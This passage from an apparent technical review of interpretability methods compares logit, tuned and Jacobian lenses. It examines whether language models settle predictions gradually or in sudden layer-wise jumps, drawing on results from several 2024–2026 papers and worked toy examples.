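Different scores can also place the same decision at different depths in real models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the logit lens to protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. The top token often matches the final one from the early layers on, while KL divergence changes little at first and clearly declines only towards the later layers. The paper concludes that the top prediction is often fixed well before the end and that later layers mainly adjust confidence. However, with only twenty standard amino acids, an early match is much more likely to happen by chance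 than with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Hu's text models show nearly the reverse. In most of them, the top token settles late, while in gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B the average KL divergence decreases gradually with depth. The entropy of the readout, or how widely its probability is spread over tokens, rises at first and then collapses in the middle of the network. The prediction would therefore seem to settle in the middle if a researcher plotted only entropy, but near the end if they plotted only the top token.

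### The Hard Decision Layer

Some jumps remain visible after averaging. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) studied how four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions. They drew 100 questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (combining facts), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level science). Each question had four options, and the prompt ended where the model had to produce a letter. At every layer they applied the logit lens and ranked only the logits of A, B, C and D. They defined the *hard decision layer* as the layer where the average rank of the model's eventual choice improves most.

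The clearest case is Qwen3-4B on CommonsenseQA. Its accuracy is 0.26 before layer 25, which is close to guessing, and 0.87 once that layer has run. The average rank of the eventual choice improves from 2.42 to 1.01, and the standard deviation of that rank shrinks from 1.07 to 0.10, so nearly all questions have their final answer on top. The remaining eleven layers add nothing to the accuracy. The other models show smaller jumps on the same dataset:

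| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Within each model, the layer where the jump occurs hardly depended on the dataset. It was the same on all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral. On SuperGPQA, it shifted by one layer for Granite and from layer 18 to layer 23 for Llama. The jump is also weak on SuperGPQA. Mistral's accuracy, for instance, rises from 0.27 to 0.33, which is hard to distinguish from sampling error.

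Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that models essentially select their answer at this layer, and suggest removing the layers above it to save computation. This conclusion fits Qwen much better than Llama, which gains another 17 points on CommonsenseQA after layer 18. They observe that the larger models have relatively earlier decision layers, but four models from four developers are too few to establish a trend.

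They then trained Qwen and Llama further on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset. The decision layer stayed the same in seven of eight cases. For Llama on SuperGPQA, it moved from layer 23 to layer 18, where it already was on the other datasets. Training raised Llama's final accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 0.80 to 0.86, but accuracy at the decision layer went from 0.63 to 0.60. The improvement must therefore have appeared in the readout at later layers, which counts against the view that Llama's answer is settled by layer 18.

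Offering three or five options instead of four did not change the layer where accuracy jumps in either model. Changing the option labels did not change that layer either, but it did change the size of the jump. On QASC, Qwen's accuracy jumps from 0.31 to 0.70 with letters and from 0.31 to 0.73 with the numerals 1 to 4. With the roman numerals i to iv, it reaches only 0.57 at layer 25 and then climbs to 0.77 by the final layer. The questions were the same, so how sharply accuracy rises depends partly on the symbol the model has to write.

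The pattern is also weaker in open-ended text. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal had models write solutions to math word problems from GSM8K and examined the layers as the models generated the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th tokens. In Qwen, the eventual top token settled around layer 25 each time, but the other leading tokens showed no clear pattern. The researchers already knew to look at layer 25, and they say only that this suggests the effect may extend to ordinary generation.

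### What a shared jump establishes

Averaging can't create a jump like Qwen's. For accuracy to rise by 61 points at one layer, the top option must change from wrong to right at that layer for at least 61 percent of the questions. If these changes had been spread over ten layers, average accuracy would have risen over ten layers. A jump in average accuracy is therefore evidence that many questions switch at the same layer, and this evidence is strong for Qwen on CommonsenseQA.

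However, the questions can all switch to the right answer at the same layer without any of them changing abruptly. If every question's margin rose steadily from −6 to +6 together, all of them would cross zero at the same layer, and accuracy would jump from 0 to 100 percent. Qwen's near-random accuracy before layer 25 counts against this explanation. With a steady rise, the right answer would score below its rivals in the early layers, so accuracy would be well under the 25 percent expected by chance. If the starting margins varied, accuracy would also start to climb sooner. This evidence applies only to the answer as the logit lens can read it.

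Identifying the hard decision layer doesn't help to distinguish jumps from ramps, because every curve has a largest change. Even among the 1,000 tokens with evenly distributed switches, chance would typically give one layer nearly 100 switches, compared with an average of 83. The same rule applied to accuracy in Balogh's table would pick layer 9 for the logit lens and layer 7 for the tuned lens, but these layers add only 6.8 and 5.6 points, and other layers add almost as much. The size of the largest change, and how far it exceeds the next largest, are more informative than its location.

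*The Ignition Index* (2026) proposes measuring the width of the transition instead. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer, and calculates how many layers the curve takes to get from 10 to 90 percent of its range:

width = ln(81) / β ≈ 4.39 / β

where β is the steepness of the curve. This avoids declaring a winner on a nearly straight ramp, but it does not undo the effects of averaging or the softmax. The "trumpet" probability above is exactly a logistic curve with β = 1 per layer, so its width is 4.4 layers, even though the margin rose evenly over twelve. The average of the 1,000 jumping tokens takes almost ten layers to cover the same range, although each token switched within one.

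Even a well-measured jump across many questions may depend on the readout. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) reports that in four models the answer to a factual question becomes readable in a single-layer jump. The jump is 41 to 52 percentage points for countries, cities and languages, but only 7 to 19 points for sports. It also notes that trained classifiers show no such jump. Information that one readout first detects at one layer may therefore have been present earlier in a form that another readout can use.

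A model answering a multiple-choice question could change format in this way if it selected the second option, represented it by its position or content, and only later converted it into the letter B. A lens that compares the four answer letters would show chance accuracy until the conversion and then a jump. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that middle layers may favour other forms of the answer, such as "b" or "second", which their analysis does not count.

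*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) provides evidence for separate steps of this kind using activation patching, which replaces internal states with those from another prompt. In the open model Olmo, patching in states from a prompt with different labels decisively promoted the new label from layer 24 when the labels were A to D, but only from layer 29 when they were unusual ones such as Q, Z, R and X. One explanation the paper offers is that layer 24 carries the answer's position and layer 29 its symbol. If so, a logit lens restricted to the symbols could miss the earlier step, and the jump would mark the layer where the model writes its answer as a letter, possibly after the layer where it chose the option.

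## Can a lens make a sudden computation look gradual?

The smoothest published curves come from the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues trained to match the model's final output. This training can produce a gradual curve even when the model computes its answer in a single step, because the lens learns to predict the answer from any clues already present in a layer. The Jacobian lens isn't trained to match the final output, but averaging distorts its results in other ways.

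### What the training target rewards

For each layer, training minimizes the average KL divergence between the final distribution p and the readout q. Consider a group of prompts that the lens cannot tell apart at some layer, so that it has to return the same q for all of them. The average KL divergence over this group is

average KL(p ‖ q) = average of Σ p(v) log₂ p(v) − Σ p̄(v) log₂ q(v)

where p̄(v) is the average final probability of token v across the group. The readout q affects only the second sum, and the total is smallest when q equals p̄. An ideal lens therefore returns the average of all the outputs the model might still produce, given what the lens can detect in the vector. A real tuned lens comes as close to this as one affine map per layer allows.

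Such a readout is a forecast, so it can improve before the event it predicts, just as a falling barometer can improve a weather forecast before any rain has formed. If later layers keep the earlier information in a readable form, the average KL divergence of the best forecast cannot rise from one layer to the next. The steady fall that Belrose and colleagues observed is therefore what a good forecaster would show on any model that gathers relevant information layer by layer.

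"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" objects to the logit lens partly because its bias makes its readouts drift in a predictable direction, which a rational agent's beliefs should not do. The paper introduced the tuned lens partly to avoid this drift. But a lens can produce a rational forecast of the model's output even if that forecast exists nowhere inside the model.

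### Two facts and one decisive step

Suppose a yes-or-no answer depends on two independent facts, a and b, each true half the time. The model writes a into the residual stream at layer 3 and b at layer 6. At layer 9, a single operation combines them into the answer. Both facts are true for this prompt, and we again ignore normalization.

Suppose first that the answer is "yes" only if a and b are both true. Before layer 3, the best probability the lens can give "yes" is the base rate of 0.25. Once a is readable, this rises to 0.5 if a is true. At layer 6, the lens can add the two facts (1 for true, 0 for false) and subtract 1.5. The result is positive only when both are true, so multiplying it by a large number brings the probability of "yes" close to 1 in that case, three layers before the model computes the answer.

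Now let the answer be "yes" if exactly one of the facts is true, so that the correct answer here is "no". Knowing a alone doesn't help. Knowing both doesn't help an affine lens either, because it can only compute a score of the form

score = w₁a + w₂b + c

The scores for "only a" and "only b" always add up to the same total as the scores for "neither" and "both", so the first two cannot both be high while the last two are both low. At best, the lens stays at 0.5 until the model writes its answer at layer 9.

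| Layers completed | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6–8 | 9 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model computed the answer? | no | no | no | yes |
| "a and b": probability of the correct answer | 0.25 | 0.5 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| "a and b": KL divergence (bits) | 2 | 1 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
| "exactly one": probability of the correct answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | nearly 1 |
| "exactly one": KL divergence (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | nearly 0 |

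The model decides both questions in one step at layer 9. The curves differ only because a weighted sum can separate the cases of the first question but not those of the second. A more powerful lens, such as a small neural network, could solve the second question by itself at layer 6, and the curve for that question would also jump three layers early.

With more facts, the predictions change more smoothly. Suppose the answer requires ten such facts, all of them true, and the model writes one at each of ten layers. The forecast probability doubles with each fact, so the KL divergence falls from 10 bits to 0, one bit per layer. This looks like iterative refinement, but the model has not yet begun to combine the facts.

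### A head start from the bias term

If a layer gives no information about the answer, the best prediction is the model's average output, which favours common words. The lens can produce this prediction with the constant b_ℓ alone. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found that this constant is almost all that training contributes in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In those layers, the directions that the tuned lens and the logit lens assign to the same token have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. When they removed the constant, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input at these depths.

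That conclusion doesn't carry over to every model. A constant guess would be right equally often at every layer, but in Balogh's measurements on GPT-2 Small, the tuned lens's accuracy more than doubles in the first layer, so the lens must be using the input by then. For the same reason, a constant cannot create a downward slope in a KL curve. It lowers the starting point, which leaves less improvement for the later layers. In Balogh's data, the logit lens makes 74 percent of its accuracy gain over the last five layers, while the tuned lens makes 56 percent of its gain there. The earlier layers therefore account for a larger share of the gain under the tuned lens, even though both lenses read the same vectors.

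*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tests whether the tuned lens itself introduces the common words it tends to rank first in early layers. The test compares each token's average probability in the readouts with its average probability in the final output. The two averages match for the tuned lens, while the logit lens gives common words far too little probability in early layers. The paper correctly concludes that the tuned lens adds no extra probability to common words. But a lens that returned the model's average output on every prompt would pass the same test, so the match cannot show that the model itself holds a provisional guess in its early layers.

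Two trained lenses can also give different predictions for the same layer while doing about equally well on the training target. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of the tuned lens on GPT-2 Small. For one version, they built the matrix from two smaller ones, with the same total number of parameters as the standard lens. Averaged over the twelve layers, its KL divergence from the final output was 0.539, against 0.543 for the standard lens, but the two lenses had the same top token only 79 percent of the time. Some of these differences are probably near ties. Still, a commitment layer depends on the top token, so it can change with the construction of the lens even when the KL curve barely changes.

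### Skipping ahead

Gurnee and colleagues say the tuned lens's main failure is that it tends to "skip ahead" to the output, as when it read "red" at an early layer on the prompt about the colour of Mars. They suggest that the lens picks up early signals of what kind of token the answer will be, then returns the most likely token of that kind. If so, it read "red" early because red is a likely colour, which happened to be right for Mars. A similar question about a blue planet would test this. If the lens also read "red" there at first, the early readout would reflect base rates.

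Another of their prompts separates the output from the computation by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They then applied the J-lens at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly". The lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", with "answer" and "equals" alongside. In the final layers, it switched to "edly", the next piece of the word being copied.

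The logit lens also showed "nine" and then "seven", but not "arithmetic" or "math" below them. In the tuned lens, "nine" appeared in some layers only at ranks below predictions of the output. The model was about to write "edly", so training a lens to match its next-token distribution would not push the lens to favour either number. The tuned lens could therefore show a smooth approach to "edly" while the same vectors went through a calculation in distinct stages.

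To compare the lenses more systematically, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, covering multi-step facts, associations, multilingual questions, order of operations, poetry and typos. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the model's output. For each prompt, they chose one token position and checked whether the concept was among a lens's k most probable tokens at any layer. Their score combines the success rates over a range of k, and a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

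The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on associations and multi-step facts and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on associations and poetry it recovered almost nothing. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token shows little else.

The ranking reverses when the lenses are judged by how closely they match the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens was the best of the three at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens. A researcher who chooses a lens by how well it predicts the output will therefore choose the tuned lens, which is the worst of the three at revealing intermediate steps.

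Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens assigns to an intermediate concept. On multi-step facts, erasing the J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as erasing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. In models of three sizes, swapping one concept for another also produced the corresponding new answer more often with J-lens directions than with those of the other two lenses.

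The J-lens has an advantage in these tests because its directions come from measured effects on the output. But the swaps required a specific new answer, not just any change, and that is harder to explain by this advantage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that the logit lens and tuned lens are largely not useful for such interventions. That is a little too strong, since erasing their directions still had about half the effect.

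### What averaging hides from the Jacobian lens

The J-lens avoids the tuned lens's training target, but it replaces everything the later layers do with one matrix, averaged over many contexts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what survives this averaging. For any direction in the residual stream, they show that

strength in the J-lens = average size of effect × consistency over later tokens × consistency across contexts

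Each consistency factor lies between 0 and 1. A lasting property such as a document's topic keeps most of its strength, while a feature whose effect changes from token to token or depends on the context loses much of it. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt that declares today "opposite day", so the model has to process everything else differently.

This loss can be total, as when the question is whether exactly one of the facts a and b is true. Fact b favours "yes" when a is false and "no" when a is true. These effects are equally large and equally common, so they average to zero. The J-lens would therefore show b having no influence on the answer, even though changing b would flip the answer on every prompt.

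The J-lens can also produce a false ramp. Suppose the model answers the "a and b" question by multiplying the two facts, so "yes" scores 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. The effect of a on this score is 1 when b is true and 0 when b is false, or 0.5 on average, and the same holds for b. If both are true, the J-lens therefore gives "yes" a score of 0.5 from layer 3 and 1 from layer 6, again three layers before the model multiplies the facts. Removing the training target doesn't prevent this, because any fixed linear map can give an answer part of its score when only part of the information is available.

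It may even be that the J-lens is a forecast too. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that if a layer's vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear regression:

average Jacobian = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Here h is the layer's vector and y is the average of the model's final vectors at the current and later positions. Under this assumption, the J-lens would predict this average. It would differ from the tuned lens mainly in predicting many positions at once and in minimizing squared error instead of KL divergence.

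Ostrow and colleagues reject the Gaussian assumption because a few entries of a transformer's vectors are often orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues themselves found that the errors from this assumption and from the model's nonlinearity in Qwen3-8B grow with distance from the output. The equivalence is therefore least reliable in the lower layers, where the tuned lens and the J-lens disagree most.

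Averaging can also hide signals that are present. Yan and colleagues rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen3-8B from only the pairs of token positions with the strongest effects on each other. They counted how many combinations of layer and position had a known intermediate concept among the top ten tokens. The average count per prompt was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the strongest 20 percent, and 16.5 with the strongest 1 percent. For multi-step facts, the count was slightly lower even with the strongest 20 percent than with all pairs.

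The layer where a word first appears in the J-lens also needs caution, because the lens's readouts are mostly noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers lack this kind of content or whether the average Jacobian fails to read it. If a word seems to appear suddenly above this region, that could therefore be the depth at which the lens starts working.

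The J-lens may not work at all on small models. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a forum post, reports that the J-lens placed the target words at a median rank of about 8,320 in early layers. Excluding the first 32 tokens of each text from the average improved this to about 400, still roughly a hundred times worse than the logit lens. The post attributes part of the problem to a few extremely large entries in GPT-2's vectors, the same property that Ostrow and colleagues cite against the Gaussian assumption. So although the readouts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 are good evidence that the tuned lens can hide steps, they don't justify using the J-lens to judge every other curve.

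### Does the model use what the tuned lens reads?

A trained lens might use clues that the model itself never uses. In their first test for this, Belrose and colleagues search for the direction in the residual stream that matters most to the tuned lens. They measure a direction's importance by replacing the residual stream vector's component along it with the average value and recording how much the lens's readout changes in KL divergence. They then repeat the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Finally, they erase the same directions in the model itself and measure how much its output changes.

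At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive overall than the lens, since even the least important directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

The second test, on Pythia 160M, checked whether the lens and the model respond in the same way. The researchers took the ten most important directions at each layer and replaced the vector's components along them with those from another randomly chosen input. They then compared how the readout changed with how the model's final distribution changed. The two changes agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

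These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens depends mainly on irrelevant clues, but they don't show that the model has already computed the lens's prediction. In the "a and b" question, the lens reads a and b at layer 6 and returns "yes". If an experimenter changes b to false, the lens's answer switches to "no". So does the model's final answer, because the model uses b at layer 9. The lens passes both tests perfectly, even though it gives the answer three layers before the model computes it.

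Both tests establish that the lens and the later layers depend on the same information, but not whether the later layers still have to combine it. We need to know that to tell gradual computation from discrete computation. In a related result, Pettyjohn and colleagues placed trained lenses throughout several models and found that the components where a behaviour was most visible were not necessarily those where changing it worked best.

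### Do the lenses agree on what comes late?

Another defence is to check whether a pattern also appears with a different lens. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this for rare tokens in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They gave five Pythia models a sequence of tokens, some distracting tokens, and then the start of the same sequence again, so that the models had to copy the next token. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and measured the depth at which the readout converged on the final prediction. The table shows how much later the readout converged for the rarest group of tokens than for the most common group, as a percentage of the model's depth.

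| Model | Delay under the logit lens | Delay under the tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Pythia 160M | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| Pythia 1B | 11.1 | 13.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 27.7 | 20.9 |

Rare tokens converged later in all five models under both lenses, so the delay is unlikely to come from the logit lens using the wrong coordinates, which the tuned lens corrects. A bias toward common words is not an obvious explanation either. In a test in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, the logit lens gave common words too little probability, which should have helped rare ones, but that test did not use this copying task. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained their tuned lenses on random token sequences, which may have affected the lenses' calibration.

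The agreement is about the order in which predictions converge, and is little evidence about the shape of each trajectory. Two lenses could both make a sudden change look gradual and still show rare words converging after common ones. The delay for rare tokens doesn't seem to come from a different way of copying them. When the researchers isolated the circuits that copy tokens of one frequency, these mostly worked for the other frequencies too. They found no reliable evidence that the models process rare and common tokens by different computations. If the same attention heads do the copying at the same layers, something other than the copying must cause the delay, which is roughly a quarter of Pythia 1.4B's depth. The researchers don't know what that is, though late MLPs contribute slightly more to rare tokens.

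On some other tasks, the lenses disagree even about which examples settle later. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the examples that Pythia 12B learned late in training are also those whose top token settles at a late layer. Over eleven multiple-choice tasks, the rank correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.66 under the tuned lens. Under the logit lens it was similar on several tasks, but it was −0.10 on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, and −0.34 on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same. The tuned lens gave 0.59 on QQP, so the two lenses support opposite conclusions about whether examples learned later also settle later.

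## How much of the answer is settled in the late layers?

One explanation of the smooth curves is that the early readouts are placeholders and the decisive computation happens in the late layers. Studies of these layers support two seemingly incompatible accounts, one in which they choose the answer and one in which they only refine an answer the model already has. The two accounts rest mostly on different measurements, several of which are consistent with both.

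### Common words come first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues make the fullest case for placeholders in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (revised March 2026). They had four open models (GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) continue English Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They decoded every layer with the tuned lens and ranked each model's tokens by how often they occur in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens, which include "the", make up 23 to 25 percent of the text.

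After Pythia's first layer, the top prediction was one of these ten tokens more than 75 percent of the time, although they account for only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80 percent of these early predictions differed from the final one. When the first layer's top token was not among the thousand most common, the final prediction differed from it almost every time. The other models showed a similar pattern. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the early layers have little context to use, so they predict words that are likely in any text, and that the later layers then revise these predictions.

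The guesses might come from the lens rather than the model. To check, the researchers retrained the tuned lens for Pythia 6.9B after reducing the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early readouts. They also point out that every layer's map has the same training target, yet common words dominate only the early layers' readouts.

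These results make it unlikely that the guesses are a simple quirk of the training loss, but a lens that predicts the output from little context would also favour common words. Gupta and colleagues attribute the guesses to the model's own training. However, that training scores only the final output, whereas the tuned lens's training scores a prediction at every layer, so the pressure to guess sensibly at layer 1 acts mainly on the lens. A more direct test would be to erase "the" from the residual stream after the first layer and check whether the later layers respond.

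The same doubt applies to the finding that determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the readout around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues infer that easier words need less computation. But a lens that ranks "the" first by default is right from the start whenever the answer is "the", so determiners may appear early partly because of that default.

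This problem affects multi-token answers less, because names are rarely among the most common words. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token became Pythia's top prediction around layer 27 of 32, the second around layer 20, and the third around layer 12. Later tokens of a name are easier to predict from the ones before them, so this fits the idea that easier predictions become readable earlier.

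### When refining means replacing

Gupta and colleagues call their account "Guess-then-Refine" and measure refinement by how often a layer's top token differs from the final prediction. They therefore count more refinement when later layers replace more guesses. Refinement means nearly the opposite in iterative inference, where each layer keeps a provisional answer and improves it.

KL divergence does not distinguish refining a prediction from replacing it. If the final layer gives "trumpet" all the probability, the divergence depends only on the readout's probability for "trumpet", not on how the rest is distributed. In the refining case below, the rest is spread over hundreds of other tokens, each with less than 1 percent, while in the replacing case most of it is on "the" at first.

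| Readout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "trumpet", both cases | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| KL divergence, both cases (bits) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Top token when refining | trumpet | trumpet | trumpet | trumpet |
| Probability of "the" when replacing | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Top token when replacing | the | the | trumpet | trumpet |

A KL curve can therefore fall evenly while the network replaces most of its early top words. The high replacement rate in Pythia is evidence that the early top word is usually not an early version of the final answer, but it doesn't show that the prediction changes suddenly, because a logit can grow steadily and still become the largest only in a late layer.

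### Options first, then a choice

Gupta and colleagues found a clearer split between earlier and later layers on tasks with a fixed set of answers. These included MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with options A to D, and SST, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt contained four solved examples. The valid options rose to the top ranks of the readout within roughly the first half of the network, then mostly changed places with one another. On MMLU, Pythia's leading option kept switching, with some bias toward A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

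To test this without a lens, the researchers used activation patching. They took the residual stream at the answer position of an SST prompt and inserted it at the same layer and position while the model processed an MMLU question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. When they patched a layer from about the middle of the network onward, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

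The patching result is good evidence that the kind of answer is fixed by the middle layers, since the MMLU question was still available at every earlier position but no longer changed the format of the answer. It is weaker evidence that the choice comes later. The researchers recorded whether an answer belonged to the MMLU options or the SST options, which does not show whether the model repeated the verdict on the film review. If it did, the choice was already in the patched state. The evidence for a separate choosing phase therefore still comes mainly from the lens, although Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also found their hard decision layers in the second half of all four models they tested.

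The lens and the patching experiment agreed on the depth of the transition in three models, but in Llama 3 8B the lens placed it too late. Gupta and colleagues defined the transition as the first layer where the valid options fill all the top ranks. In Llama 3 8B, the word "neutral" took one of those ranks on SST, and a lowercase letter sometimes did on MMLU. The model had narrowed down the kind of answer before the readout met the definition.

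### Smaller updates in the second half

By contrast, Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half of the network only refines the current prediction. They worked mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and repeated the main analyses on other Llama 3.1 models and on Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Unless they say otherwise, their results come from ten math word problems chosen at random from GSM8K.

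One measure of a layer's contribution is the length of its update divided by the length of the residual stream vector it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. Steady growth of the residual stream would by itself make the ratio decline gradually, so the sharp drop suggests a change in what the layers do.

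The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. Through much of the first half, updates pointed partly against the residual stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. In the second half, updates pointed partly along it, which would strengthen existing features. The researchers caution that this measure can miss new features that a layer writes while strengthening or erasing old ones.

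Next, they skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the updates of later layers changed:

influence of layer s on layer l = |u_l − ū_l| / |u_l|

where u_l is layer l's normal update and ū_l is its update when the model skips layer s. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so that averaging would not hide a dependence that occurs only rarely. Layers in the first half had a strong influence on later layers, while those in the second half had little. Yet skipping a second-half layer changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier one.

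In a variant, the researchers skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for some layers at the very top. The second-half layers therefore seem to work mostly on the next token, without producing intermediate results that later tokens use.

Csordás and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at single tokens with an average vector, to find out up to which layer the model still uses information from those tokens. In an arithmetic example, every token of the problem mattered until about the middle of the network, but very little after that. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear, but the second half of the network again contributed little that depended on earlier tokens.

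If models used extra depth for extra steps of reasoning, later layers should matter more on harder questions. The researchers found no such shift on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, or on MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of factual steps. They used 20 random examples for each level or number of steps, so they could have missed a small shift.

A further comparison used two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Linear maps from the smaller model's layers best predicted the layers at the same relative depth in the larger model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps. This directly supports gradual computation, but it comes from one pair of models, and two layers can hold similar information without performing similar operations.

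Qwen 3 32B was an exception to the general pattern. Its early layers made smaller relative updates than its late ones, and each made little use of what the others had computed at earlier tokens. The model seemed to combine information from different tokens only from around layer 40 of 64. So even within one model family, the layers' role does not always change in the middle of the network.

### What a skipped layer cannot tell

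Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B barely affects the other layers' updates or the predictions for later tokens, but does change the current output. This result is compatible with late layers determining the answer. For example, suppose a single late layer selects "trumpet" over "piano" by changing the logits directly, and no later layer or token uses that selection. Skipping the layer would then have the same effects.

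The results also fit many small updates that each favour the right token independently. They fit less well with error correction. If each layer repaired what the previous one had left wrong, skipping a layer should change what the next ones do. The word "merely", which Csordás and colleagues use to describe the work of the second half, is therefore too strong. Their results show that these layers matter for the current answer, but not that the answer was ready before they ran.

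### Jumps near the output

Some readouts suggest that a lot happens in the final layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the J-lens's top tokens included the token that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about to produce. This accuracy was near zero in the first third of the network, rose slowly through the middle, and jumped steeply in the final few layers. They call these the "motor" layers because they interpret the vectors there as driving the next word. When a prompt asked the model to introspect while counting to five, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" stayed near the top of the readout until the final few layers, where the next token replaced them.

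Part of this jump comes from the lens itself. In the middle layers, the J-lens also gives high scores to words that may come much later in the text. Near the last layer, it approaches the logit lens, which matches the model's output exactly after that layer. Gurnee and colleagues warn that layer-to-layer changes in their measurements could be artifacts of the method. The jump shows where the next token comes to dominate the J-lens readout, but the model may have determined that token earlier.

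Smaller models can show a jump at the last layer alone. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to 3,085 sentences with a missing word and tracked the probabilities of the words that people had suggested for the gap. These probabilities changed sharply between the penultimate layer and the last in GPT-2 and in RoBERTa, which is trained to fill in hidden words. They rose gradually in Pythia 160M, a model of similar size.

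GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Pythia uses two separate ones. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues suspect that the geometry of Pythia's embeddings explains its smoother curve. If so, the shape of the curve depends on this design choice, and the layers between embedding and unembedding may work in much the same way in all three models. But the models also differ in their training data, and RoBERTa was trained on a different task, so comparing these three models cannot isolate the cause.

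GPT-2's jump is barely visible in accuracy. Balogh found that the last layer of GPT-2 Small raised the logit lens's accuracy by less than 5 points. This small net gain combines larger gains and losses. Balogh identified seven neurons in the last MLP whose joint activity marks predictable text, and all seven were active at 77,950 of 204,800 tokens. At those tokens, the MLP moved the correct next token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. It changed whether the correct token ranked first in about 14 percent of these cases, for a net gain of about 5 percentage points. It also lowered the correct token's probability by an average of 0.02.

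*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes another late divergence, in a 28-layer model told not to use a certain word. Under the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21, counting from 0, and then began to rise. When the model obeyed, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell, while in failures it kept rising. Without the instruction, the two groups of prompts followed nearly identical curves. The logit lens may have missed an earlier difference between the groups, but something in the last few layers lowered the word's probability only when the model obeyed.

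### Settled according to which reading?

A prediction settles at a very different depth when the reading includes the remaining layers. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) passed the residual stream from a middle layer through the model's own later layers, while limiting what it could still collect from other tokens. In the strictest version, they replaced all further attention with a typical attention output estimated from the position's own vector. In a looser version, the position could still attend to earlier tokens, but those tokens could no longer exchange information with one another.

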